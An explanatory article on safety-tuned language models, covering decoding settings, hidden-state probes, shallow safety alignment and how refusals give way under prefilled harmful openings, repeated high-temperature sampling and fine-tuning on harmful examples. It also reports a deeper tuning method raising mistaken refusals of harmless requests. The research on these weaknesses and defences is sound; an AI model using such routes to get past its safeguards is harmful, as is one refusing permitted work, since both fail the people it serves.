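# What Sampling and Probing Reveal About Refused Content in Safety-Tuned Language Models

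## Refusals, sampling settings and hidden states

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Developers who release such models to the public usually give them extra training, called safety tuning, so that they decline harmful requests. A response that declines is a refusal. Any other coherent response is a non-refusal, including harmless ones such as a vague answer or a change of subject.

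A refusal alone does not show whether safety tuning destroyed the model's ability to answer or left that ability in place and trained the model to refuse anyway. Researchers can investigate this without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training, by collecting many replies to the same request under different sampling settings or by examining the model's intermediate calculations while it refuses.

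### From a prompt to a reply

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool for non-experts, mentions that one of Meta's Llama models splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A final step, the unembedding, converts the last layer's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

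The model generates one token per run. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the tokens before it, so the opening strongly affects what follows. A reply that begins like an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and safety tuning acts most strongly on those first few tokens.

The rule for picking a token from the probabilities is the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature changes those proportions first. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

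p(i) = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely token, and higher values flatten the distribution. Top-k and top-p sampling also remove unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p under the name nucleus sampling. It argued that a fixed k suits few contexts because the number of reasonable next words can range from one to hundreds.

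Suppose a reply can start with one of four tokens. R begins a refusal, while A, B and C begin other replies. The scores for R, A, B and C are 5, 2, 1 and 0.

| Setting | R | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| T = 1 | 93.0% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| T = 2 | 69.4% | 15.5% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0 | 0 |
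| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row. Greedy decoding and top-p sampling at 0.9 both produce a refusal every time, although the model assigns 7% of its probability to other openings. Doubling the temperature raises that share to 31%. A refusal rate therefore depends on the decoding settings as well as the model, and the settings may contribute as much as the model to a rate of 100%.

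High temperatures can make a model's output incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues found that unrestricted sampling from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model from OpenAI, produced incoherent text even at T = 1. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but that together are sampled too often. The tail exists because, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out, the softmax gives every token some probability. Raising the temperature increases the tail's total probability. When refusals become rarer at high temperature, some of the replies that replace them may be gibberish, so every experiment of this kind needs a judge, either a person or another model, to label each response.

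### How refusals get into a model

A base model is a network that developers have pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Pretraining does not single out any requests for refusal, so Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, could directly ask the base versions of three small open models questions that the tuned versions tend to refuse. A base model may still not answer, because it continues text, and the likeliest continuation of a question may be another question. It may also occasionally refuse, since people decline things in its training text.

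Safety tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns by imitation. Developers pair prompts with example replies and train the network to predict those replies token by token. For harmful prompts, the example reply is a refusal. This training raises the probability of refusing similar prompts, and since probabilities sum to one, the total probability of all other replies must fall. The training does not specifically target the harmful content.

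*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, is the standard account of reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations. It then trained a second network, the reward model, to score replies according to human preferences, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring replies. If the raters prefer refusals to harmful answers, the model learns to refuse. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty at each token for drifting from the imitation-trained model, because a model optimized too strongly for the reward starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

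The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To calculate it, outputs are drawn from the first distribution, and the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second is averaged. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order. Measured with natural logarithms, a coin that lands heads 93% of the time has a divergence of 0.44 from a fair coin, while the fair coin has a divergence of 0.67 from the biased one.

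Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Developers supply pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and train the language model on the pairs directly. For a harmful prompt, the preferred reply is typically a refusal and the rejected one an answer. The method rests on a formula for the best possible outcome of reward training with a KL penalty, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

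π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x under the reference model, where training starts. The reward is r, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal tuned model is the reference model with its replies reweighted. Suppose the reference model answers a request 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time, and the reward for a refusal is one point higher than for an answer. The tuned model then answers about 17% of the time if β is 0.5, and about 7 times in 100,000 if β is 0.1.

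Under the formula, two answers with equal reward keep their relative odds, however low that reward is. If the reference model favoured one such answer over the other by 20 to 1, so does the ideal tuned model on the rare occasions when it gives either. Taken literally, this means preference training makes refused answers less likely without changing how equally rewarded ones rank against each other. Real models may not follow the formula exactly, because the derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) assumes a model that can adopt any distribution, whereas a real network has a fixed architecture and sees a limited number of pairs. The formula also describes only outputs, and two networks with the same outputs can differ internally.

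Current models often go through all of these stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, describes base training followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (DPO) and reinforcement learning. The developers released checkpoints from each stage, so outsiders can measure how each one affects safety. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) did this for the 7-billion-parameter version in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, their judge model marked 39.0% of the base model's answers as unsafe, compared with 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO raised the rate, and reinforcement learning partly reversed the increase, leaving it at 3.9% in the final Instruct model. A second benchmark showed the same pattern, with 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% for the final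 model.

In this pipeline, imitation produced most of the drop in harmful answers, and the later stages, which also train for other things, reversed a little of it. Latif and colleagues collected only one response per request, so a rate of 3% could mean that the model always answers 3 requests in 100, or that it answers every request 3% of the time. Only repeated sampling can distinguish the two. The difference hardly matters to a developer who wants a single overall figure, but it matters a great deal to anyone asking whether the content is still in the model. The other 61% of the base model's answers were not necessarily refusals, since a rambling or irrelevant continuation also gives no harmful help.

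### Looking inside: hidden states, the logit lens and linear probes

A model passes the prompt through a series of layers before producing scores. Each layer takes in the vector at every token position, computes an update and adds it to that vector. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) studies Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google with 34 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore produces 680 hidden states in this model, not counting the input vectors. Each position can draw on information from earlier positions but not from later ones.

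Hidden states can't be read directly. One way to decode them is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the unembedding step, which normally runs only on the last layer, to an earlier layer. This shows which tokens the model would rank highest if its calculation stopped there.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used it on questions about capital cities. They gave GPT-2 Medium the capital of France as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. The top token was "Poland" at layer 18, then changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19 and stayed the same after that. They traced the switch to the update from a single component of layer 19. When they inserted that update into nonsense text that had made "China" the top token, "Beijing" replaced it. Across the whole set of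 countries, however, this intervention brought the right capital to first place only 21.3% of the time.

The lens can mislead in two ways. A token that ranks first halfway through the layers may have dropped out by the last one, as Lincroft and colleagues warn, and information the model depends on may never appear as a top token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that the lens gave no plausible predictions for two open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper suggests that layers may represent the same feature differently, in which case the final output step is the wrong decoder for an early layer.

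A linear probe predicts a property directly from the hidden state, without using the vocabulary. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hidden states carry a country's latitude. They feed the model a bland sentence about each of 200 countries, save the hidden state at the last token, and look for 2,560 weights that make the weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state come close to the latitude. Shrivastava and Holtzman fit their probes by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The researcher then tests the probe on countries left out of the fitting. A good score means that the latitude, or something correlated with it, can be recovered from the hidden state by simple arithmetic.

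The held-out countries are essential because a probe with 2,560 weights, 200 examples and no penalty can usually fit any labels, even random ones. A probe may also pick up something correlated with its target. For example, a probe for latitude may be detecting climate or language. Shrivastava and Holtzman concede that keeping the probe simple makes it less likely, but not impossible, that the probe itself learns the answer from the training labels.

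### Suppressed or removed?

Suppression keeps content out of a model's usual output, but the model can still produce or represent it. Removal means that the model no longer contains the content in any form that it, or someone examining its hidden states, could use. Much of the thinking about this distinction comes from machine unlearning, a field that tries to make trained models forget particular data. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort the field's methods by whether they aim at removal or suppression, and class fine-tuning a model to decline, with replies like "I don't know", as suppression. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, add that methods for suppressing outputs are more like alignment techniques than unlearning.

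This classification sorts methods by their purpose, but a method can do more or less than its designers intended. Training a model to refuse could, in principle, also erode the underlying knowledge. Ren and colleagues discuss methods that did less than intended. In one case, a model that researchers had trained to forget certain facts made up an answer to a full question but answered correctly when given only a fragment of it. For that fact at least, the training had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

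Refusals can be just as sensitive to wording. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) put 200 harmful English requests to a larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo model and found no unsafe compliance under greedy decoding. The unsafe compliance rate averaged 13.7% across translated variants of the requests. This suggests that the model had not lost the ability to answer, although the judge graded compliance and not the quality of the answers.

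Showing that a model retains refused content is easier than showing that the content was removed. Clearly recovering the content once refutes removal, but a failed attempt may only mean that nobody tried the right prompt, layer or probe.

Ren and colleagues define the ideal result of unlearning by comparison with a model retrained without the data in question. Even that model will sometimes produce the missing content, so never producing it is the wrong standard for success. For example, Bogen and colleagues note that a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may still generate a particular number after every copy of it is deleted from the training data. A sensible test is therefore whether the tuned model does better at producing the content than a similar model that never learned it. Such a model seldom exists, so in practice researchers use substitutes such as wrong answers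 of the same kind or the base model.

### Output, representation and use

"The model still knows it" can mean at least three things, and the experiments that support one of them often get cited for another.

The weakest claim is that the model can still produce the content with some probability. If tuning had removed the content, it would appear in a large sample no more often than it would by guessing. For example, a model might be tuned to refuse questions about the capitals of the 248 countries and territories that Merullo and colleagues worked with. If it knew the names of the capitals but not which belonged where, it would answer Warsaw for Poland about 0.4% of the time. If Warsaw instead made up 30% of the non-refusals, tuning could not have removed the answer, however rare non-refusals were. For open-ended requests, nobody can calculate the guessing rate so precisely, and a fluent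 answer with invented details can be mistaken for the real content.

A claim about representation is that the hidden states still carry information about the content while the model refuses. Shrivastava and Holtzman call this representational access, as opposed to the generative access that a user gets by reading an answer. If tuning removed the content, a probe or lens should do no better on the tuned model than on one that never learned it. The main complication is the prompt. A question about Poland puts "Poland" into the hidden states whatever the model knows, and a probe may do well using that alone. Representation also does not guarantee output, since the information could be present in a middle layer on every run and never reach the reply.

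The strongest claim is that the model uses the refused information in other tasks, such as comparing two things or giving advice, even when no one asks for that information. If safety tuning had removed the information, it could not affect these tasks, and editing the hidden states that supposedly contain it should not change any output that would depend on it.

A model does not always use the information that can be read from its hidden states, as Zahedi and colleagues showed in an experiment with a harmless prompt. They asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A refined version of the logit lens found "Texas" in two places, at the word "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the last word of the prompt from layer 23. They then replaced the Texas component of the hidden state with one for California. At "Dallas", this changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, and across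 40 such swaps between American cities, the model gave the new state's capital 92% of the time. At the last word, the same edit succeeded in at most 8% of cases. The state was readable in both places, but the model worked out the capital only from the copy at the city's name. The ordinary logit lens typically found that copy only from layer 22, so someone relying on it could have missed the one the model used.

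This result comes from one small model, tested on the 25 American questions out of 46 that it answered correctly. Still, experiments on refused content should meet the same standard. To show that a model uses the information a probe recovers, they need an edit to the hidden states that changes the model's behaviour. A correlation between what a probe recovers and what the model does on a related task is weaker evidence, because both may depend on something else in the prompt.

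## Safety tuning changes the first few tokens most

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety tuning mostly changes the base model's distribution over the first few tokens of a reply. This is enough to begin a refusal, but it leaves later predictions largely as they were. They named this pattern shallow safety alignment. If they are right, a tuned model can still produce the rest of a harmful answer when its reply doesn't begin with a refusal.

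### A refusal phrase is enough

Qi and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. The tuned Llama began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the tuned Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The sampling settings may exaggerate this uniformity. The experiments used a default temperature of 0.9 and top-p of 0.6, and with that top-p, any token with at least 60% of the probability is always chosen.

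The researchers then started each of the base models' replies with a refusal phrase and had the model write the rest. GPT-4 scored every reply for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

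When their answers began with the most effective refusal phrase, the base models gave about as few harmful answers as the tuned models did with no phrase (0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma). This is probably because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to comply, and a base model learns this from its pretraining text. Tuning can therefore reduce harmful answers just by making the opening of a refusal likely, since the base model can already finish one.

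The weights are identical in every row of the table. Llama answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully, but only 2.1% after a few fixed words, so a harmful-answer rate near zero isn't evidence that the content is gone. The experiment doesn't establish that real safety tuning takes the shortcut, so the researchers also had to compare the tuned models with their base versions.

### Comparing the models token by token

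Qi and colleagues first collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They gave the tuned and base models the same instruction x and the same first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer y, and compared their predictions for token k using the KL divergence:

D_k = sum_v π_tuned(v | x, y_<k) · log [ π_tuned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

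The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and y_<k stands for the tokens before position k.

In both model families, the divergence between the tuned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. At the first position, the tuned model strongly favours a refusal, while the base model does not. Once the text already contains several tokens of a harmful answer, the two models predict similar continuations.

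The position of the change affects what the model does once a reply has begun. Suppose a base model starts a reply with opening A half the time, and follows A with content X half the time. Tuning could cut the probability of A to 0.001 and leave the probability of X after A unchanged. Or it could keep the probability of A the same and cut the probability of X after A to 0.001. Either way, the tuned model produces the full answer, A followed by X, once in 2,000 replies. But when a reply does start with A, the first model continues with X half the time and the second only once in a thousand. Per-token divergence distinguishes the two cases, and the measured curves look like the first.

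Qi and colleagues interpret the curve as showing where the model uses its KL "budget", the total drift from the starting model that preference training allows. That reading is loose, because the penalty in preference training applies to replies that the model itself generates, and a tuned model almost never generates these harmful answers. The curve is more useful as a test of how the tuned model behaves on text it would rarely generate. If tuning had erased the content, the tuned model should predict the later tokens of a harmful answer quite differently from the base model, but on average it doesn't.

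Averages can hide important differences between the models. Late in any text, the preceding words limit what can follow, so two related models will agree on grammar and repeated terms whatever the tuning did. Qi and colleagues mention earlier work that found the same decline in differences between models on text unrelated to safety. The measure also gives a word like "the" the same weight as the one technical detail an answer depends on, so a model could lose that detail and the curve would barely change.

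A more direct test is to let the tuned model write the continuation itself. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the tuned Llama model produced a harmful reply in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%. Even with 40 tokens, the model did not produce a harmful reply in the other 43% of cases, which suggests that the tuning has some effect beyond the opening.

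A further experiment, which changed the model's weights, comes closest to showing that the first tokens keep the model safe. Fine-tuning the safety-tuned Llama model on 100 harmful examples raised its harmful-answer rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. The rate reached only 4.6% when the penalty was strong on the first five tokens and weak on the rest, compared with 86.2% when it was weak on every token.

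### Why another draw can undo a refusal

If a refusal depends on its first few tokens, every sampled reply has some chance of missing them, and after that little in the model pulls the reply back. Let q be the chance that a single reply is harmful. The chance of at least one harmful reply among n independent ones is

1 − (1 − q)^n

As in the earlier four-token example, a higher temperature usually increases q, and a strict top-k or top-p rule can set it to zero.

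To measure this effect, Qi and colleagues used an existing test that varies the temperature (up to 1.0), top-k and top-p. It draws one reply per setting, at least 49 for each instruction, and counts the instruction as a failure if any reply is harmful. The tuned Llama model failed on 54.9% of the instructions in HEx-PHI and 84.3% of those in a second benchmark, MaliciousInstruct.

The model could produce these figures even if it rarely answered a harmful request on any single try. If every instruction carried the same risk and the 49 replies were independent, a q of 1.6% would produce the 54.9%. The same model scored 1.5% before the fine-tuning described above. The real q varies between instructions and settings, and replies at very low temperatures are nearly copies of one another. The test also leaves out the system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer that can encourage refusals.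 Still, the shallow account predicts only a small q, and a small q is enough to show that tuning has not removed the answers, provided that the judge is right and the harmful replies contain real content.

### Training refusals to go deeper

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to how models are trained. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever generates the start of a harmful answer. As a result, neither method does much to train the model to recover after it starts one.

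Their remedy was to make such examples artificially. They took 256 harmful instructions and paired each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They then trained the model to produce r after the first k tokens of h, even though the resulting text breaks off mid-sentence and reads oddly. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise they drew k at random from 1 to 100. The training loss was

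0.2 · E[−log π(r | x, h_≤k)] + 0.8 · E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

where E denotes an average over the examples. The second term uses harmless instructions x′ with the model's own earlier replies y′, to keep its ordinary behaviour in place. Meta had not released its tuning data, so the researchers applied this training on top of the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat instead of building it in from the start.

Afterwards the divergence from the base model was much higher on the later tokens of harmful answers. The rates of harmful answers fell as well:

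| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worst reply across sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Worst reply across sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Usefulness fell only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

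The sampling results fit the claim that shallow tuning makes refusals fragile, but they don't rule out another explanation. Half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals, and extra training on those could also make the model more likely to open with a refusal. The right comparison would have been a model trained for just as long on ordinary refusals alone. The last two rows are better evidence that the tuning reaches past the first few tokens, because those responses already begin with a harmful opening and the model can only recover after it.

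Training the model to refuse at greater depth probably left much of the harmful content in place too. When the researchers fine-tuned the deepened model on 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to 55.2% of HEx-PHI, compared with 88.9% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. A hundred examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to so many other requests.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

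Training examples contain whole refusals, often hundreds of tokens long, yet the later tokens have little effect. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because the base model already continues a refusal confidently once it has begun, so the remaining tokens produce only a small gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the training loss changes as each weight changes, and a smaller gradient produces a smaller adjustment to the weights.

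They assume that after some position in the reply, the base model gives the actual next token a probability p greater than 1 − ε, for some small ε. The formal version allows this confident stretch to begin arbitrarily late, but the argument is convincing only if the stretch begins after just a few tokens. The derivation then goes as follows.

For the softmax step, a matrix A records how much each probability changes when each score changes. With the probabilities written as a column vector **p**, the matrix is A = diag(**p**) − **p** **p**ᵀ. Its eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1, which means that the sum of its squared entries, ‖A‖², cannot exceed the sum of its diagonal entries. That sum is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Keeping only the actual next token's term gives

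‖A‖² ≤ 1 − p² < 2ε

The scores in turn depend on the model's weights θ. If the size of that dependence is at most a constant C, the chain rule gives

‖∇_θ p‖ < C · √(2ε)

Under supervised fine-tuning, the loss for one token is −log p, and its gradient is −∇_θ p / p. The size of the gradient is therefore less than C · √(2ε) / (1 − ε). This limit is about 0.14C when ε is 0.01, and it shrinks towards zero as the base model becomes more certain.

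The DPO gradient contains the same log-probability terms for the refusal minus those for the rejected harmful answer, multiplied by a factor of at most β. The same limit applies to each term if the base model also assigns high probability to the later tokens of the harmful answer.

All this holds for the first training step. Each step makes the late predictions slightly less certain, and Lyu and colleagues track the loss of certainty with

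ε_(k+1) = ε_k + C · √(2ε_k) · η‖∇L‖ + (B/2) · η²‖∇L‖²

where k now counts training steps, η is the learning rate, L is the loss and B limits the curvature. If the learning rate is small enough for the number of steps, ε stays small and the late predictions end up close to the base model's. The proof takes it as given that training succeeds on the early tokens. It explains why the late ones stay put.

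The bound on ∇_θ p also implies that a small change in the weights hardly affects a near-certain prediction, whatever caused the change. The bound therefore applies to the curve that Qi and colleagues measured along harmful answers, even though imitation of refusals never includes such answers. If the base model is nearly certain how a harmful answer continues, training on refusals will barely change that prediction.

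Lyu and colleagues measured how certain the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are of the next token, using the 256 instructions from the training remedy with their refusals and harmful answers. For both kinds of reply, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, far from near-certainty. They acknowledge that this supports only a "soft" version of the assumption, but point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do.

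The difference between 0.5 and 0.99 is large. For a single token, the gradient of −log p with respect to the scores has a length between 1 − p and √2 · (1 − p), which we can use to check the bound. The table gives both as multiples of C, using the 1 − p² form of the bound.

| Probability of the actual next token | Upper limit from the bound | Upper limit from the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
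| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.40 |

The bound is useless at a probability of 0.5 because it exceeds the largest value that the exact calculation allows for any token. The exact calculation gives a late token at 0.5 about half the signal of a token that the base model considered very unlikely. That is a real reduction, but one Llama refusal that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long, and hundreds of half-strength signals could outweigh a handful of full-strength ones. The argument about harmful answers is weaker still, because a token's probability responds to its own score at the rate p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5.

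The explanation can survive in a weaker form. An average of 0.5 may combine many near-certain tokens, which contribute almost nothing, with a few very uncertain ones. Signals from uncertain tokens can also cancel. Suppose the base model continues a refusal with wording M half the time and wording N half the time, and the training refusals use M and N equally often. The examples with M push its probability up, those with N push it down, and the net effect is zero. The same holds for any distribution, because the probabilities always sum to one:

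sum_v p(v) · ∇ log p(v) = ∇ sum_v p(v) = 0

So the base model only needs to continue refusals in roughly the same proportions as the training examples do, without being certain how a given refusal continues. The measured probabilities are consistent with such a match but don't prove it. The match may also be unusually close in this dataset, because Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals and one of the two models tested was its base version.

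Young (2026) proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that the training signal concentrates on the positions where a reply's harmfulness is decided and vanishes beyond them. Intuitively, if every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, shifting probability among them cannot make the reply safer. This explanation doesn't require the base model to be confident about the wording, but it does require the opening to determine how harmful the reply will be, which is plausible for a reply that starts with "I cannot".

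The structure of the loss and the training data may also help explain why early tokens change most. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that early tokens receive stronger gradients partly because they influence every later prediction. That is equally true in pretraining, where models do learn to predict late tokens, so it can't be the full explanation. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that what distinguishes the preferred reply in preference data is often in its early tokens. When it is, preference training provides less signal for changing later tokens.

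### Tuning that reaches later tokens

None of these explanations makes shallowness inevitable, and at least one tuning method has changed models' predictions well beyond the first few tokens. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tuned reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Each model was first fine-tuned on 100 harmful prompts with replies that assess the request, identify the harmful intent and then refuse. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4o graded both the reasoning and the answer. One reward required an explicit safety assessment, another penalized harmful content anywhere in the reply, and others covered consistency and usefulness. The training also included mathematics and coding problems, and adjusted the safety updates so they would not work against the reasoning updates.

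Sun and colleagues then calculated the per-token KL divergence between each tuned model and its starting model. The divergence was high throughout the response on safety data but low on general data, so the training had not simply changed all of the model's writing.

The comparison with Llama and Gemma is imperfect because the starting points were finished reasoning models, mostly versions of DeepSeek-R1, rather than raw base models. The meaning of the curve also depends on which replies were used to measure it. If they were harmful answers, as in the 2024 experiment, a sustained divergence means that the tuned model is less likely than the original to continue them at every point. If they were safe replies that assess the request at length, the divergence may mostly reflect that the tuned model has learned to write such assessments.

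The method raised the share of adversarial prompts that the 7-billion-parameter model handled safely on the WildJailbreak benchmark from 53.2% to 98.4%. These tests varied the prompts but not the sampling settings, so they don't directly test the prediction about repeated draws. The method also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Even with extra training to reduce this, the average rate of mistaken refusals across three benchmarks was 22.3%, up from 4.7% in the starting model.

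*ShallowDefend* (2026) reports an intermediate pattern in a model that assesses a request before stating a decision. The model's versions with and without safety training diverge throughout the assessment, most strongly near the token that states the decision. They gradually converge after that token, as one would expect from Young's result if a model determines whether a request is harmful partway through its reply.

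## Temperature and refusals in recent open models

Earlier research, recounted by Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that changing only the decoding settings could make open models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. In their own tests of seven newer models, refusals became less reliable as the temperature rose. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) also found unstable refusals in four slightly older models, but those models complied least often at the highest temperature. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies differ in their truncation rules, prompts and what they count as a change.

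### Temperature and truncation can pull in opposite directions

Suppose a reply can begin with one of two tokens: R, which starts a refusal, or A, which starts an answer. If R's score is 6 points higher than A's, the probability of A at temperature T is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(6/T))

| Temperature | Probability of A | Probability of A with top-p at 0.9 | At least one A in ten replies, no truncation |
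|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 0 | 38.5% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 71.9% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes A about 19 times as likely. Sampling with top-p at 0.9 still excludes A at both temperatures, because R alone has more than 90% of the probability. R's share falls below 90% once the temperature exceeds 6/ln 9, or about 2.73. At that point, A's chance of being sampled jumps from zero to about 10%, then rises gradually with temperature.

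Top-p can also fail in a different way when the vocabulary is realistically large. Suppose the example has 100,000 more tokens, each scoring 15 points below R. At T = 1 they have 3% of the probability together, and top-p at 0.9 still keeps only R. At T = 2 they have 98% and R's share drops to 1.8%, so top-p must include most of the 100,000 to reach its target, and the output is likely to be gibberish. Top-k with k = 20 would prevent this by keeping only R, A and 18 of the others, which gives R 94% and A 4.7% at T = 2.

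Howard and colleagues ran into this problem with Llama-3.1-8B, which by default uses top-p at 0.9 and no top-k. In a pilot, their gibberish detector flagged 70.5% of its replies at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. They switched that model to p-less sampling, which adapts its cut-off to the shape of the distribution. The other six models kept their recommended settings, which combine top-p between 0.8 and 0.95 with top-k at 20 or 64. The experiment therefore measures the effect of temperature under truncation strict enough to keep the text readable.

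### How many refusals survive

Besides Llama, Howard and colleagues tested three models from Google's Gemma 4 family and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest being Qwen3.8-27B. They used 2,650 prompts from the JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak benchmarks. A model should refuse 1,300 of these prompts and answer the other 1,350.

Each model first replied to every prompt with greedy decoding, and three judge models decided by majority vote which replies were refusals. The researchers then sampled ten replies per prompt at each of three temperatures and counted how many of the original refusals remained. They counted a refusal as lost if the new reply was gibberish, but they did not count the gibberish as a non-refusal.

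At T = 2, an average of 91.9% of greedy refusals remained refusals. The rate ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench. Gibberish, which made up as much as 7% of Qwen3.8-27B's output on WildJailbreak, partly explains its low rate there.

Looser truncation may also have contributed. Qwen3.8-27B ran with a top-p of 0.95, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B with 0.8. On JailbreakBench, both kept about 97% of their refusals at T = 1, but at T = 2 the larger model kept 87.1% and the smaller one 94.1%. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of top-p.

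Sampling ten replies to a prompt reveals more than sampling one. The table gives the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding for which at least one of the ten replies was a coherent non-refusal. The last column gives the same share with refusal-gated decoding, a defence that Howard and colleagues propose.

| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 2 with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
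| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

Sampling can produce non-refusals without a high temperature. At T = 1, Qwen2.5-7B gave at least one non-refusal for 17.2% of the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. Doubling the temperature raised that to 25.1%, so most of the effect for this model comes from switching from greedy decoding to sampling. Llama's rate rose fivefold between T = 1 and T = 2.

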